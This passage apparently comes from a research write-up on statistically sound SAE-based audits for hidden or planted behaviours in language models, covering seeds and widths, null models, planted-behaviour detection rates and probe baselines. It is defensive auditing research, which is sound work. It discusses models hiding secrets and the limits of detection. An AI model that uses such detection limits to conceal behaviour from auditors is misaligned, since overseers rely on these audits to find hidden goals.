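For step 2, three seeds each at widths of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 would give nine dictionaries with 1,032,192 latents in total. If a hit in any of them counts, the Bonferroni threshold is again about 5 in 100 million. If each dictionary is trained on the same number of tokens, all nine would take about four times as much compute as one dictionary of the largest size. Wu and Che have tried several seeds in an audit, but comparing widths appears to be only a proposal so far.

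A latent that appears only at the largest width may represent a rare feature. If a latent disappears at larger widths, it may have split into several latents, and the auditor can test the likely pieces as a group. The auditor shouldn't dismiss a latent because it appears with only one seed, since many easily interpreted latents are unstable. Such a latent needs its own causal test on transcripts that weren't used to find it.

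Cywiński and colleagues used a good null model for step 3. They extracted the same kind of evidence from the original model, before it had learned its secret. This evidence didn't improve the auditor's guesses, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. An auditor of a new model may have no such version to compare with. Shuffled labels and SAEs with frozen decoders are possible substitutes, but no published audit seems to have used either.

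Step 4 is the most useful because it measures the detection rate that a negative result depends on. All three studies of planted behaviours did part of this step, but they didn't match the rarity of the behaviour or vary the width. The auditor would need to match how often the behaviour appears both in the audit transcripts and in the text used to train the dictionary. If the real audit uses dictionaries trained on the suspect model, the test also needs dictionaries trained on the copy with the planted behaviours, so that they have a chance to learn those behaviours.

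The number of different behaviours limits how precisely the auditor can know the detection rate. If the search finds 8 of 16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%. If it finds all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 86% for behaviours of that kind. Repeating the same search 16 times on one model doesn't count as testing 16 behaviours. Planting many behaviours in one copy would save compute, since one set of dictionaries could serve for all of them, but the behaviours might interfere with one another.

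Sheshadri et al. and Cywiński et al. have both carried out step 5, and simpler methods did better overall. For a known behaviour, an auditor can also train a probe on the activations or use their average difference between the two sets of transcripts as a direction. Each method tests one direction instead of a million, so splitting can't weaken it and the auditor doesn't need to correct for dictionary size. If such a method finds the planted behaviours and the SAE doesn't, the activations contain the information and the dictionary failed to capture it. An SAE is more likely to be worth using when the auditor can't say in advance what the behaviour might be, and the planted tests should be hardest for that case.
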